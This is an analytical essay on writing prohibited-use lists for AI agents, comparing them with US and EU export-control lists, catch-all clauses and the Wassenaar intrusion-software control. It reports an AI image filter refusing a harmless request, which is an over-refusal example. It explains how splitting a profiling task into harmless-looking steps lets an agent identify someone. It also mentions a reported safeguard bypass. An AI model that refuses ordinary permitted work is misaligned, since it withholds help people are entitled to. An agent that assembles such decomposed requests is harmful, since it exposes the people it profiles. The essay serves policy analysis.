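# How to write lists of forbidden uses for general-purpose AI agents: lessons from export controls and dual-use research oversight

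## What a list of forbidden uses is and how it can fail

A prohibited-use list sets out the uses that a provider or a law forbids. AI companies publish such lists in their usage policies, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a model, and legislators have begun to write them into law. The practice is much older than AI. Export-control authorities list goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and the bodies that oversee risky biology list pathogens and kinds of experiment that need extra review. These lists cover dual-use things, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. They have caught harmless work, missed dangerous work, fallen out of date, and given people an incentive to work around them.

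The newest lists cover AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, a code shell or email to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The older regimes offer decades of drafting experience, but differences in the volume and speed of review limit how much of it applies to agents. A licensing officer or research review committee can take weeks to assess a transfer or project before it goes ahead, while an agent provider receives enormous numbers of requests and has seconds for each.

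### One task, many ends

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches for everything public about a named person and writes it up as a profile. It typically starts with only a full name and an affiliation, then searches public sources, filters out noise and reconciles conflicting evidence. The profiles were over 90% accurate, took under ten minutes and cost less than $3 each, and the agent outperformed human analysts. The team assumed the profiler was a stranger who starts from sites such as Google Scholar, so people who leave fewer public traces may be harder to profile.

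Many people might want such a profile. Chen and colleagues mention a harasser or phisher choosing a target, a headhunting firm screening candidates, and an online shop adding to its customer records. They also want individuals to be able to run the audit on themselves, to see what a stranger could learn. A journalist looking into a minister's business interests would ask for much the same thing. The agent runs the same searches and opens the same pages for all of them, and the profiles could be identical. The harm depends on how the person then uses the profile, which the provider usually cannot see.

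Forbidden uses are hard to list for a general-purpose agent because the provider sees a name and an instruction but rarely a purpose. When a user does state a purpose, the provider has little means of checking it, since a stalker can claim to be a recruiter. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the result the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff": a restriction that reduces misuse also reduces legitimate use, and may reduce legitimate use more. Their example is the content filter on DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, which responded with a policy warning to a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

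### What a prohibition can attach to

The drafter of a prohibition has to choose what it applies to. There are four main options, and each requires the enforcer to find out something different.

| The prohibition attaches to | Example for the profiling task | What the enforcer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| The item or technique | No facial recognition to identify the person | Which tools the agent runs |
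| The purpose | No profile compiled in order to harass | Why the user wants it |
| The outcome | No profile that reveals where a person in hiding lives | What the work produces |
| The user | No profiling except by vetted investigators | Who is asking |

Real lists contain all four. In Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a page of guidance from the company behind the Claude models, facial recognition software and websites are off limits to agents whatever the user's motive. That is a ban on a technique. The company's main policy takes another route for profiles: Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a ban on compiling dossiers on individuals "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target", which joins a technique to a purpose. Among the bans in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is one on using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse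 people about what is authentic. There the test is the result, and a user who meant no deception can still fail it. (Overseers of biology research in the United States ask a similar question when they consider whether an experiment could make a pathogen more dangerous.)

The plainest prohibition on users comes from export control. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of companies and other organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, added 142 names in 2025 and granted only 16 new licences for listed companies from April to December, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Anderljung and Hazell suggested that AI developers could check their customers against the list.

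Bans on techniques, purposes, outcomes and users each have drawbacks. A provider can observe techniques directly, but they are poor evidence of harm. Drafters usually care about purpose, which is the hardest of the four to observe. A ban on outcomes requires someone to predict what a use will lead to. A ban on users requires identity checks, and a user who passes them may still do something terrible later. Drafters therefore combine these bans, and the quality of a clause depends a good deal on the combination.

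### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes rules as generalisations that serve a background justification. For example, a legislature that wants responsible drivers sets the minimum driving age at sixteen, knowing that age predicts responsibility only roughly. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, such as driving by a careful fifteen-year-old. It is also under-inclusive because it permits conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid, such as driving by a reckless thirty-year-old. Schauer's other example is a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed", which, read literally, excludes a well-behaved guide dog but permits bears and pigs.

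Suppose a provider writes, "No agent may compile a profile of a named person from several sources." This rule stops a woman checking what others can find out about her, a recruiter whose candidate agreed to a background check, and a journalist investigating a minister. It doesn't stop a violent former partner who wants only a current address and can get it from one source, or a user who describes the target without giving a name. Adding "without that person's consent" would allow the woman's search and the recruiter's check but still stop the journalist, because the minister would not consent. Anthropic handles this with exceptions, including ones for journalism and for tracking that people have agreed to, provided the exempt activity does not serve a purpose it prohibits. These exceptions narrow the ban considerably, but the enforcer must still judge the purpose of the activity, which was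 the difficult question to begin with.

Careful drafting reduces these errors without removing them, and on Schauer's account having a rule at all means accepting some of them. If the waiter admits every pleasant dog and turns away every unpleasant animal, the sign on the door is only a rule of thumb. It becomes a rule in Schauer's sense, an "entrenched" generalisation, when people treat it as a reason for decision even where it gives the wrong answer. He describes a continuum, with strict rule-following towards one end and case-by-case judgement towards the other. Strict rules interest him mainly because they allocate power, keeping the decision with whoever wrote the sign rather than whoever is at the door. For an AI agent, the decision-maker at the door is often software, either the model itself or a filter that screens its work. How literally that software should apply the list therefore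 depends on how much discretion the company wants to give it.

Schauer also notes in a footnote that one error is easier to fix than the other. Letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, and few people would object. Using a sign about dogs to eject a bear extends the rule to an animal it doesn't mention, and the bear's owner may reply that the restaurant could have listed bears if it wanted to exclude them. He adds that this asymmetry depends on whether it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. Someone who thinks mainly about mass-casualty weapons will answer differently from someone who thinks about a company closing a journalist's account.

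### Rules and standards

A drafter who doubts they can get the wording right can write something vaguer. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving over 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". The speed limit is a rule, while the vaguer instruction is a standard, which leaves the officer to decide what safety requires in each situation. A standard for an agent might be "do not use the agent to invade people's privacy".

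*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because each person deciding how to act, and each adjudicator afterwards, has to work out the content again. Because the work of applying a standard recurs with every case, the choice depends heavily on the number of cases. A rule takes less work overall when *n* × *s* is greater than *W*, where *W* is the extra work of writing the rule, *s* is the extra work of applying the standard to one case, and *n* is the number of cases. Suppose a precise clause on profiling takes 200 more hours to draft than a one-line standard, and saves one minute of judgement per case. It saves time overall after 12,000 cases. A court might not see that many disputes of one kind in a century, while a large AI provider could plausibly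 see them within weeks.

Variety, however, favours standards over rules. The more the cases differ, the more situations the drafter of a rule has to foresee (missing relatives, business partners, public officials, the dead), and much of that work goes on situations that never come up. With a standard, somebody works out the answer only for the cases that arise. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, similar cases than to rare, varied ones, where standards save more work. Requests to agents are both frequent and varied, so the drafter has to compare the work involved clause by clause, not once for the whole usage policy.

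Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a law intends when they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them. Vague standards make this difficult even when a language model applies them to requests at little cost to the provider, which seems to remove the main objection to standards. The recruiter still has to guess how the model will read "invade people's privacy", and may find out only when the account stops working.

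Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also warns against blaming rules in general for a fault of crude ones. He distinguishes how finely a command separates kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies that detail. A rule can contain a dozen exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely. A usage policy that forbids too much may therefore need a more detailed rule, and replacing the rule with a standard is only one of the remedies.

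### Gaps, upkeep and split tasks

Lawmakers use catch-all clauses to cover cases that a list leaves out. These clauses apply to unlisted items or acts when the person knows, or hears from the authorities, that they serve a forbidden end use, meaning the final use of an item or a piece of help. In export control, an ordinary pump can need a licence once the seller learns that it is going to a chemical weapons plant. OpenAI's policy has a looser provision that doesn't depend on what the user knew. The company reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

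Whoever maintains a list also has to add, narrow and delete entries as technology and its uses change. OpenAI's public changelog has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The earliest clarifies a ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, but that ban is no longer on the list. Anthropic says its examples for agents are not exhaustive and promises to add more as agents become more capable.

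A user can also get around a list by decomposition, dividing a forbidden task into parts that each look permitted. Chen and colleagues give an example. A researcher with an anonymous account posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the name masked, and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the poster's city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent can combine these details to identify the researcher, though each lookup would seem harmless on its own. Chen and colleagues call this the mosaic effect.

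Whether a provider notices a forbidden use depends on the unit of judgement, meaning whether the rule is applied to one request, one session, one account or a whole project. Anthropic uses at least two units. Its real-time safeguards may block a particular output, which the company says does not by itself indicate a violation, while warnings, suspensions and terminations apply to a user's access as a whole. Judging a single request allows a quick decision but provides little evidence. Judging an account or a project shows more of the pattern, but the provider has to retain and examine more of what its users do, and a project spread over several accounts or companies may still go unnoticed.

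### Volume and speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 export licence applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days on each. They take this long because the review has several stages. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bureau has nine days for an initial review, after which other agencies may have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to one committee and, if necessary, a second. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, with a few permitted pauses. Officials can also check in person how goods are used. In fiscal year 2025, the bureau completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all after the goods had shipped.

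United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at roughly 29,000 messages a second. That is about as many messages in one second as the bureau handled applications in the year. The service has probably become busier since then. In July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported the company's newer user count.

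The comparison is exaggerated in one respect, because most messages don't come close to a forbidden use and most exports never need a licence application. But exporters do the first sorting themselves by checking their goods against the control list and applying when they find a match. The bureau answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from them in fiscal year 2025. Users of an agent don't check their requests this way, so the provider has to do all the sorting, mostly by machine.

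OpenAI once required something closer to a licence. Developers had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. The company dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later, and moved to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Companies now enforce their rules after the fact on a scale no licensing office has handled. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, a total that includes breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions as well as forbidden uses. In the same six months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

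Some AI developers still review uses in advance when someone requests an exception. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and the approval covers only that partner and use under those conditions. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Applicants can explain their purpose and support it with evidence, much as exporters do, so experience from export controls applies fairly directly. But someone who asks an agent for a profile of a neighbour has not submitted an application, so the list must be worded to work without the information an application would provide.

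## Export-control lists and their catch-all clauses

A control list describes goods by characteristics that an exporter can check without knowing anything about the buyer. The catch-all clauses address the buyer's purpose.

### Inside a control-list entry

*The Commerce Control List*, published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), covers equipment for making chemicals in entry 2B350. The 2 marks the category, materials processing; the B marks the product group, which includes production and testing equipment; and the 3 marks the reason for control, chemical and biological weapons. The EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, has an entry with the same number and very similar wording.

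The entry covers reaction vessels with an internal volume of more than 100 litres and less than 20,000, if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a material on a short list. The list includes glass, titanium, tantalum, fluoropolymers and high-nickel alloys. These materials resist corrosion, which makers of drugs and pesticides need as well as makers of nerve agents. An engineer can check both the volume and the materials from a drawing and a materials certificate, and will get the same answer whoever the buyer is.

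Many entries also define items by what they were designed for, because no list could describe every component of every weapon. Entry 9A350, for example, covers aircraft sprayers that could spread biological agents, along with nozzles and similar devices "specially designed or modified for fitting to aircraft". Notes to the entry address likely disputes. One excludes sprayers that demonstrably cannot deliver an infectious aerosol, and another names the methods for measuring droplet size, so that exporters and officials should get the same number.

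The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* describe the American definition of "specially designed" as having a "catch" and a "release". The definition catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the control-list entry, and it catches parts, accessories and software for use with a listed item. It then releases screws, washers and springs; parts that do the same job in an unlisted product already in production; and parts the maker developed for general use. To claim the general-use release, a company needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes or marketing plans.

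The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the catch with a garage door opener. One entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically, and an opener sends a coded signal that could in principle do that. But its range is short and its coding simple, so it lacks the properties that matter for detonation. A transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would fall under the entry. The test depends on the designer's purpose, which leaves written records. It is still harder to apply than a volume limit in litres because, as the law firm Steptoe notes, in many cases it is unclear which properties bring a product within an entry.

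Entry 2B350 covers a 200-litre glass-lined vessel going to a maker of heart medicine but not an 80-litre one, so a determined buyer could avoid the control by ordering several smaller vessels. Covering the medicine maker's vessel is tolerable because the entry doesn't ban its export. The exporter may have to apply for a licence, depending on the destination, and the medicine maker's supplier can expect to get one. An AI provider that copied the form of the entry without having a licensing office would prohibit uses that an export-control system would only send for review.

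### How the American catch-all works

In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced catch-all controls on ordinary goods useful for weapons of mass destruction. The controls are now part of the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American dual-use exports. They apply to any item subject to those regulations.

Each clause begins with named end uses. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (section 744.2) covers nuclear explosives, nuclear facilities outside international inspection, and sensitive fuel-cycle plants such as those that separate isotopes. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* (section 744.3) covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, and those of any range almost anywhere if they are to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain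 chemical and biological weapons end-uses* (section 744.4) covers chemical and biological weapons in every country. The clauses also list the stages of work, from design through production to maintenance and repair, so they cover a replacement seal for an old weapons plant as well as a new reactor.

An exporter who knows that an item will go to one of these uses needs a licence. "Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Its definition, which the law blog Compliance & Enforcement quotes in full, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The regulations have used the phrase "high probability" since 1996 without giving a number. Under the missile clause, an exporter who knows that goods will go into a rocket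 in one of the named countries needs a licence even if they cannot find out the rocket's range.

Most exporters never learn that much, so in practice the system relies on instructions for handling suspicion. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives more than two dozen warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a freight company listed as a product's final destination. Exporters may take the customer's word and have no duty to investigate unless they see a red flag or another rule expressly requires it. When there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, then review all the information again. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter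 who ships anyway risks a finding that they had "knowledge" all along.

The guidance also forbids "self-blinding". A company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want a product for, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability under a knowledge standard by not asking questions.

The authorities often know more than the exporter, particularly through intelligence. The Bureau can therefore inform a company that a particular export, or any export of specified goods to a particular customer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in or diversion to a forbidden activity. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. Only one senior official can give or direct it, and a written notice must follow an oral one within two working days. GlobalSpec's *Control Policy*, which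 reproduces the regulations, shows that a notice applies even to goods already on their way. An exporter who has received no notice must still obey the rest of the clause. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the Bureau's growing use of these notices, including to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China.

The regulations allow few exceptions once the catch-all applies, and none for the chemical, biological and missile clauses. Under those clauses, the Bureau must refuse a licence if it decides that the export would make a "material contribution" to the forbidden activity.

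Section 744.6 separately restricts what people may do. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, no US person may "support" the listed weapons activities without a licence, even if every item involved is foreign and outside American jurisdiction. Support includes shipping such items between foreign countries, moving them within one, facilitating either, and "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the end use. An American engineer who repairs a German pump at a chemical weapons plant in a third country would therefore need a licence and would almost certainly not get one. The section also covers work for military intelligence bodies in several countries, including China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding other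 military and intelligence users, but as of August 2026 the regulations had not added them.

### The European clauses

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 has similar clauses but divides responsibility between exporter and authority differently. Under Article 4, an unlisted dual-use item needs an authorisation when the authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It also covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left the EU without permission. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. Each member state may extend the requirement to exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use.

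| What the exporter has | United States (sections 744.2 to 744.4) | European Union (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A notice from the authority | Needs a licence | Needs an authorisation |
| Knowledge of a forbidden end use | Needs a licence | Must notify the authority, which decides |
| A suspicion that enquiries have not removed | Should drop the sale or put the facts to the Bureau | Depends on national law |
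| No warning signs | May proceed | May proceed |

Article 5 applies the same approach to cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. The control list already covers some surveillance tools, including items connected with intrusion software, which governments added to the international list in 2013. Exporting an unlisted cyber-surveillance item requires authorisation when the authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own due diligence must notify the authority.

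Of all the export rules, this clause comes closest to the kind of harm that worries AI providers. A weapons end use usually involves a physical facility and materials that only a few buyers want, but internal repression may involve the same software that police use lawfully against kidnappers, so an exporter has to judge how a government will behave. The drafters narrowed the clause by requiring all three of the following elements that a prohibition can attach to: a technique (covert surveillance), a design test, and a purpose.

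### One order, followed through each test

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for four 80-litre glass-lined reactors from a clothing wholesaler abroad. The wholesaler declines installation, even though the price includes it. The wholesaler's country is not under an embargo.

Assuming no other entry applies, the control list doesn't cover the order. Each vessel is 20 litres too small for 2B350, and although the four together hold 320 litres, the volume threshold applies to each vessel separately. The wholesaler isn't on the Entity List either, so neither the item nor the customer by itself triggers a licence requirement.

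The exporter next checks the named end uses. Nothing suggests rockets or nuclear work, but corrosion-resistant reactors are useful for chemical weapons, and section 744.4 applies in every country. At this stage the exporter doesn't know of any such use. However, reactors don't fit a clothing wholesaler's line of business, and the buyer has turned down a routine service. These two facts probably don't amount to a high probability of a prohibited use, but both are red flags, so the exporter now has a duty to inquire.

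Suppose the wholesaler replies that it is buying for a dye works that supplies its fabrics, and the dye works confirms the order and explains that its own engineers install all its equipment. The exporter can then reasonably treat both flags as resolved and ship. If the wholesaler becomes evasive, or names a factory that nobody can find, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau. If the enquiries reveal that the vessels are going to a chemical weapons programme, the exporter has knowledge and needs a licence, which the Bureau will refuse if the vessels would contribute materially to the programme.

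The Bureau can also intervene after a convincing answer, for example if it has intelligence that the dye works is a front. Once it informs the exporter, the reactors need a licence, even if they are already on a ship. If the buyer instead gets the reactors from a non-American supplier and hires an American engineer to install them, the reactors may be outside the Bureau's jurisdiction, but section 744.6 applies to the engineer if they know that the work may assist the weapons programme.

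An EU exporter with the same order would reach the same result on the list. The member state it was exporting from would determine whether its unresolved suspicion meant it legally needed an authorisation.

The example depends on the exporter seeing the whole order. A buyer who ordered one reactor from each of four suppliers would look less odd to each supplier. The example also depends on a third party, the dye works, that can confirm the buyer's story, and an AI agent usually has no such party to contact.

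### Evidence on how well catch-alls work

Licence and denial figures are a poor measure of how well these clauses work, because a low number of denials could mean that the clauses deter people or that they catch nobody. An exporter who drops a suspicious sale may never file an application, so the figures omit one of the clauses' main successes. They also omit buyers whose cover stories are good enough to raise no flags. And exporters who know that a sale would contribute materially to a chemical weapon have little reason to apply, since the Bureau must refuse the application.

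There is better evidence on how exporters experience catch-all clauses, and much of it concerns the meaning of "knowledge". GW Thompson Law criticises a case in which the Bureau attributed knowledge to an exporter because of an outside tip-off, without addressing whether the recipient had read it. Export Law Blog objects that the definition does not settle when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. The Bureau's red-flag guidance partly answers this objection. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so firms need procedures for bringing suspicions to senior staff. This makes the duty clearer but increases the burden on a large company, where one salesperson's email may be enough to establish the company's knowledge.

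In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a new definition of "knowledge", based on what a reasonable person would have known, and a safe harbour for exporters who took specified steps. The 2026 regulations still contain the old language on conscious disregard and wilful avoidance. Exporters who are unsure can telephone the Bureau, ask for a formal advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

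Catch-alls also vary from place to place. EU rules allow some of this variation by letting each member state decide whether the catch-all applies when an exporter only suspects a prohibited use, so companies selling the same product can face different duties in different member states. A design test in the list doesn't guarantee consistency either. Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that states differ in how strictly they read "specially designed or modified" for software.

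The Bureau may tell US persons that an activity "could involve" support for a forbidden use, which is a lower threshold than knowledge. In October 2022 it used this power to restrict work on advanced chip production in China. The rule now excludes packaging steps that leave a chip's technology level unchanged and clerical work such as arranging shipment, and it exempts many Americans employed by companies based in the United States or allied countries. The notice let the Bureau act quickly, but the Bureau later had to add much of the detail that a list entry would have had from the start.

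### Whether existing rules already cover AI

An article from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, argued when GPT-4 was new that these clauses already prohibit much AI misuse. If someone exports an American model knowing that it will help to develop a missile, sections 744.2 to 744.4 apply to the model as they would to a pump. If a US person uses any model to help develop a biological weapon, section 744.6 applies, even if the model is foreign, open source or the product of basic research. The article adds that this approach avoids a constitutional objection to restricting publication, because it regulates what a person does rather than information. The approach also works when officials can't define a technical threshold for dangerous AI, which is the usual difficulty with a list.

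The same paper acknowledges three limits to the rules. They don't apply when nobody knows that an activity could support such weapons and the Bureau hasn't warned that it could. They don't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside American jurisdiction. They also don't cover activity wholly within the United States that involves no foreign person. The knowledge limit matters most for agents, because a provider that sees only a chemistry question doesn't know of any forbidden end use. The domestic gap also matters, because a provider's usage policy has to cover an American who asks an American AI agent for help with a nerve agent, and export law leaves that case to other statutes.

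According to Brockmann, a control list can cover an AI model as software, if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, or as technology, if it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms rarely qualify because they have so many other uses. Training data becomes easier to classify as developers select and label it, since their choices show more about the model's purpose. A model trained on a weapons maker's own data may well qualify. An off-the-shelf model probably won't, even if it ends up in a weapon, and Brockmann thinks that controlling all such models would seriously disrupt research and trade. A test based on what a model was designed for therefore works better for narrow systems than for the general-purpose agents that a prohibited-use list has to govern.

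Brockmann also points out that governments agree on far less outside weapons of mass destruction. Treaties make it clear that helping a chemical weapons programme is wrong, but no comparable agreement identifies which military and security uses of AI are unacceptable, so an official judging a targeting system has less guidance. Brockmann suggests that states name the AI end uses that should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and add list entries for specific technologies such as facial recognition.

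*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (Just Security, 2025) reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no tricks to get round safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled military technical data in at least one category of weapon or equipment. An expert on American military export rules helped make that judgement, but nobody built anything to check whether the information was right.

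The article argues that rules written for separate transfers between known parties are poorly suited to these outputs. The exporter is obvious when an engineer emails a drawing abroad, but less so when a user in China gets the same information from an American model. The most defensible candidate is the company that runs the model, which can face civil liability even if the user tricked the model. Exemptions for published information help only partly, since a model can combine public facts into something that nobody has published. Deciding whether one document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. A developer can't make that decision for every output, and blocking every topic on the lists would make the product far less useful.

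Overbroad rules can also impede safety work. Evaluators should ask whether a model could help someone weaponise anthrax, but Lawfare warns that even an informal conversation about this with a foreign colleague may raise problems under the rules for military information.

CSET and Just Security disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of rule. Controls on listed information depend on its content and can apply even when the exporter is not at fault, which is very demanding for a service that constantly produces new text for strangers. Catch-all clauses depend on what the exporter knows, so a provider could serve most users without investigating them and look more closely when something was odd. That seems the better model for a usage policy, but it would revive exporters' complaint about when a company counts as knowing something. If a user tells an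 agent about a weapons plan and no employee reads the conversation, it is unclear under the existing definition whether the company knows.

### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the US government applied an "is informed" notice to frontier AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to public reporting, another American company had raised concerns about a way round the models' safeguards that could give users powerful hacking capabilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

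The department cited its power over emerging technologies and also section 744.22(b), a clause similar to the weapons catch-alls that concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible on the public record but finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had not previously treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An essay from the Harvard Law Review also objects that a user with an account has only potential access to outputs that don't exist yet, and that the Bureau has said potential access is not a release.

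In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and if officials believed a flaw exposed dangerous capabilities to foreigners, stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits afterwards was cautious. The main attraction of a notice is speed, since a list entry would have taken far longer.

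The order's prohibition covered all foreigners, but Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users registered without stating their nationality, that they could disguise their location with commercial software, and that an American could pass any output to a foreigner. Anthropic could therefore comply only by cutting off Americans as well, whereas a chip exporter that receives a notice about one customer can comply by not shipping to that customer.

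The department began to narrow the order after two weeks. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the restrictions by July 8. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly process for next time, in which the Bureau would work out which technical characteristics of a model concern it and then publish them in a holding category of the control list. Other developers could then check their own models against the list.

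## The 2013 export control on intrusion software

The 2013 control-list entry was meant to stop repressive governments from buying spyware, but it also covered much of the ordinary work of defending computers. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from fallen regimes showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology. Campaigners then pressed the British government to restrict exports of software that can intercept a target's email, messages and webcam (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

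Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that agree on common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods and apply them through their own export laws. In December 2013 the group added "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic to the lists. According to SecurityWeek, the additions were meant to make business harder for spyware companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team.

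### The definition

The definition has two parts, and software must meet both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American proposal to adopt the control, gives the full definition.

Under the first half of the definition, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the machine.

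The second half of the definition requires that the software either extract or alter data on the device, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude a few kinds of product, including debuggers, copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment.

The drafters controlled products made or adapted to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. According to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, this was apparently because a control on malicious code would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples. A government's spyware usually includes one program that runs on the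 target's phone and another that the police use to install and direct it, and the entry was meant to control the second.

### Why ordinary security work fell within the words

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. A typical exploit defeats the machine's protections and makes a program follow outside instructions, so it meets both halves of the definition, just as spyware does. The control didn't cover exploits themselves, but it did cover tools that generate them automatically. Bratus and colleagues call automatic generation the most promising way to find out which flaws most need fixing.

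The technology entry covered vulnerability reports because the Bureau interpreted "technology" to include proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. An American who privately explained to a German manufacturer how an attack on its product worked could therefore be exporting controlled technology.

Incident response had a similar problem. Criminals use command-and-control tools to direct botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the people trying to shut a botnet down send copies of those tools to colleagues in other countries. The tools fit the entry's description because they operate and communicate with intrusion software. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) treats this problem and the effect on vulnerability reports as bigger concerns than the objections that got most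 of the attention.

Some of the other examples are more debatable. Bratus and colleagues say that Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and changing how programs run, "squarely fits" the definition, although the industry uses it for debugging and security patches. A licensing officer could reply that the first half of the definition covers only software designed to evade antivirus software or defeat a sandbox, and that nobody designed Detours for either purpose. But a company would rely on that reading at its own risk. An early analysis in Just Security warned that such doubts could discourage security work and add legal costs even where the drafters did not mean to interfere.

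### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. The only licence exceptions would be some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points. It also removed an exemption for mass-market software.

Applicants would have to describe the product's functions in a letter and hand over parts of the source code on request. The Bureau would look favourably on exports to most American subsidiaries, to established commercial partners in friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case and consider human rights among other factors. It would normally refuse a licence for products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities.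 A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet. Penetration testers may need both capabilities to imitate a capable attacker.

The Bureau described the proposal's impact as "unknown" and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. It thought encryption rules already covered most of the products and expected to issue broad licences to make up for the exceptions those products would lose.

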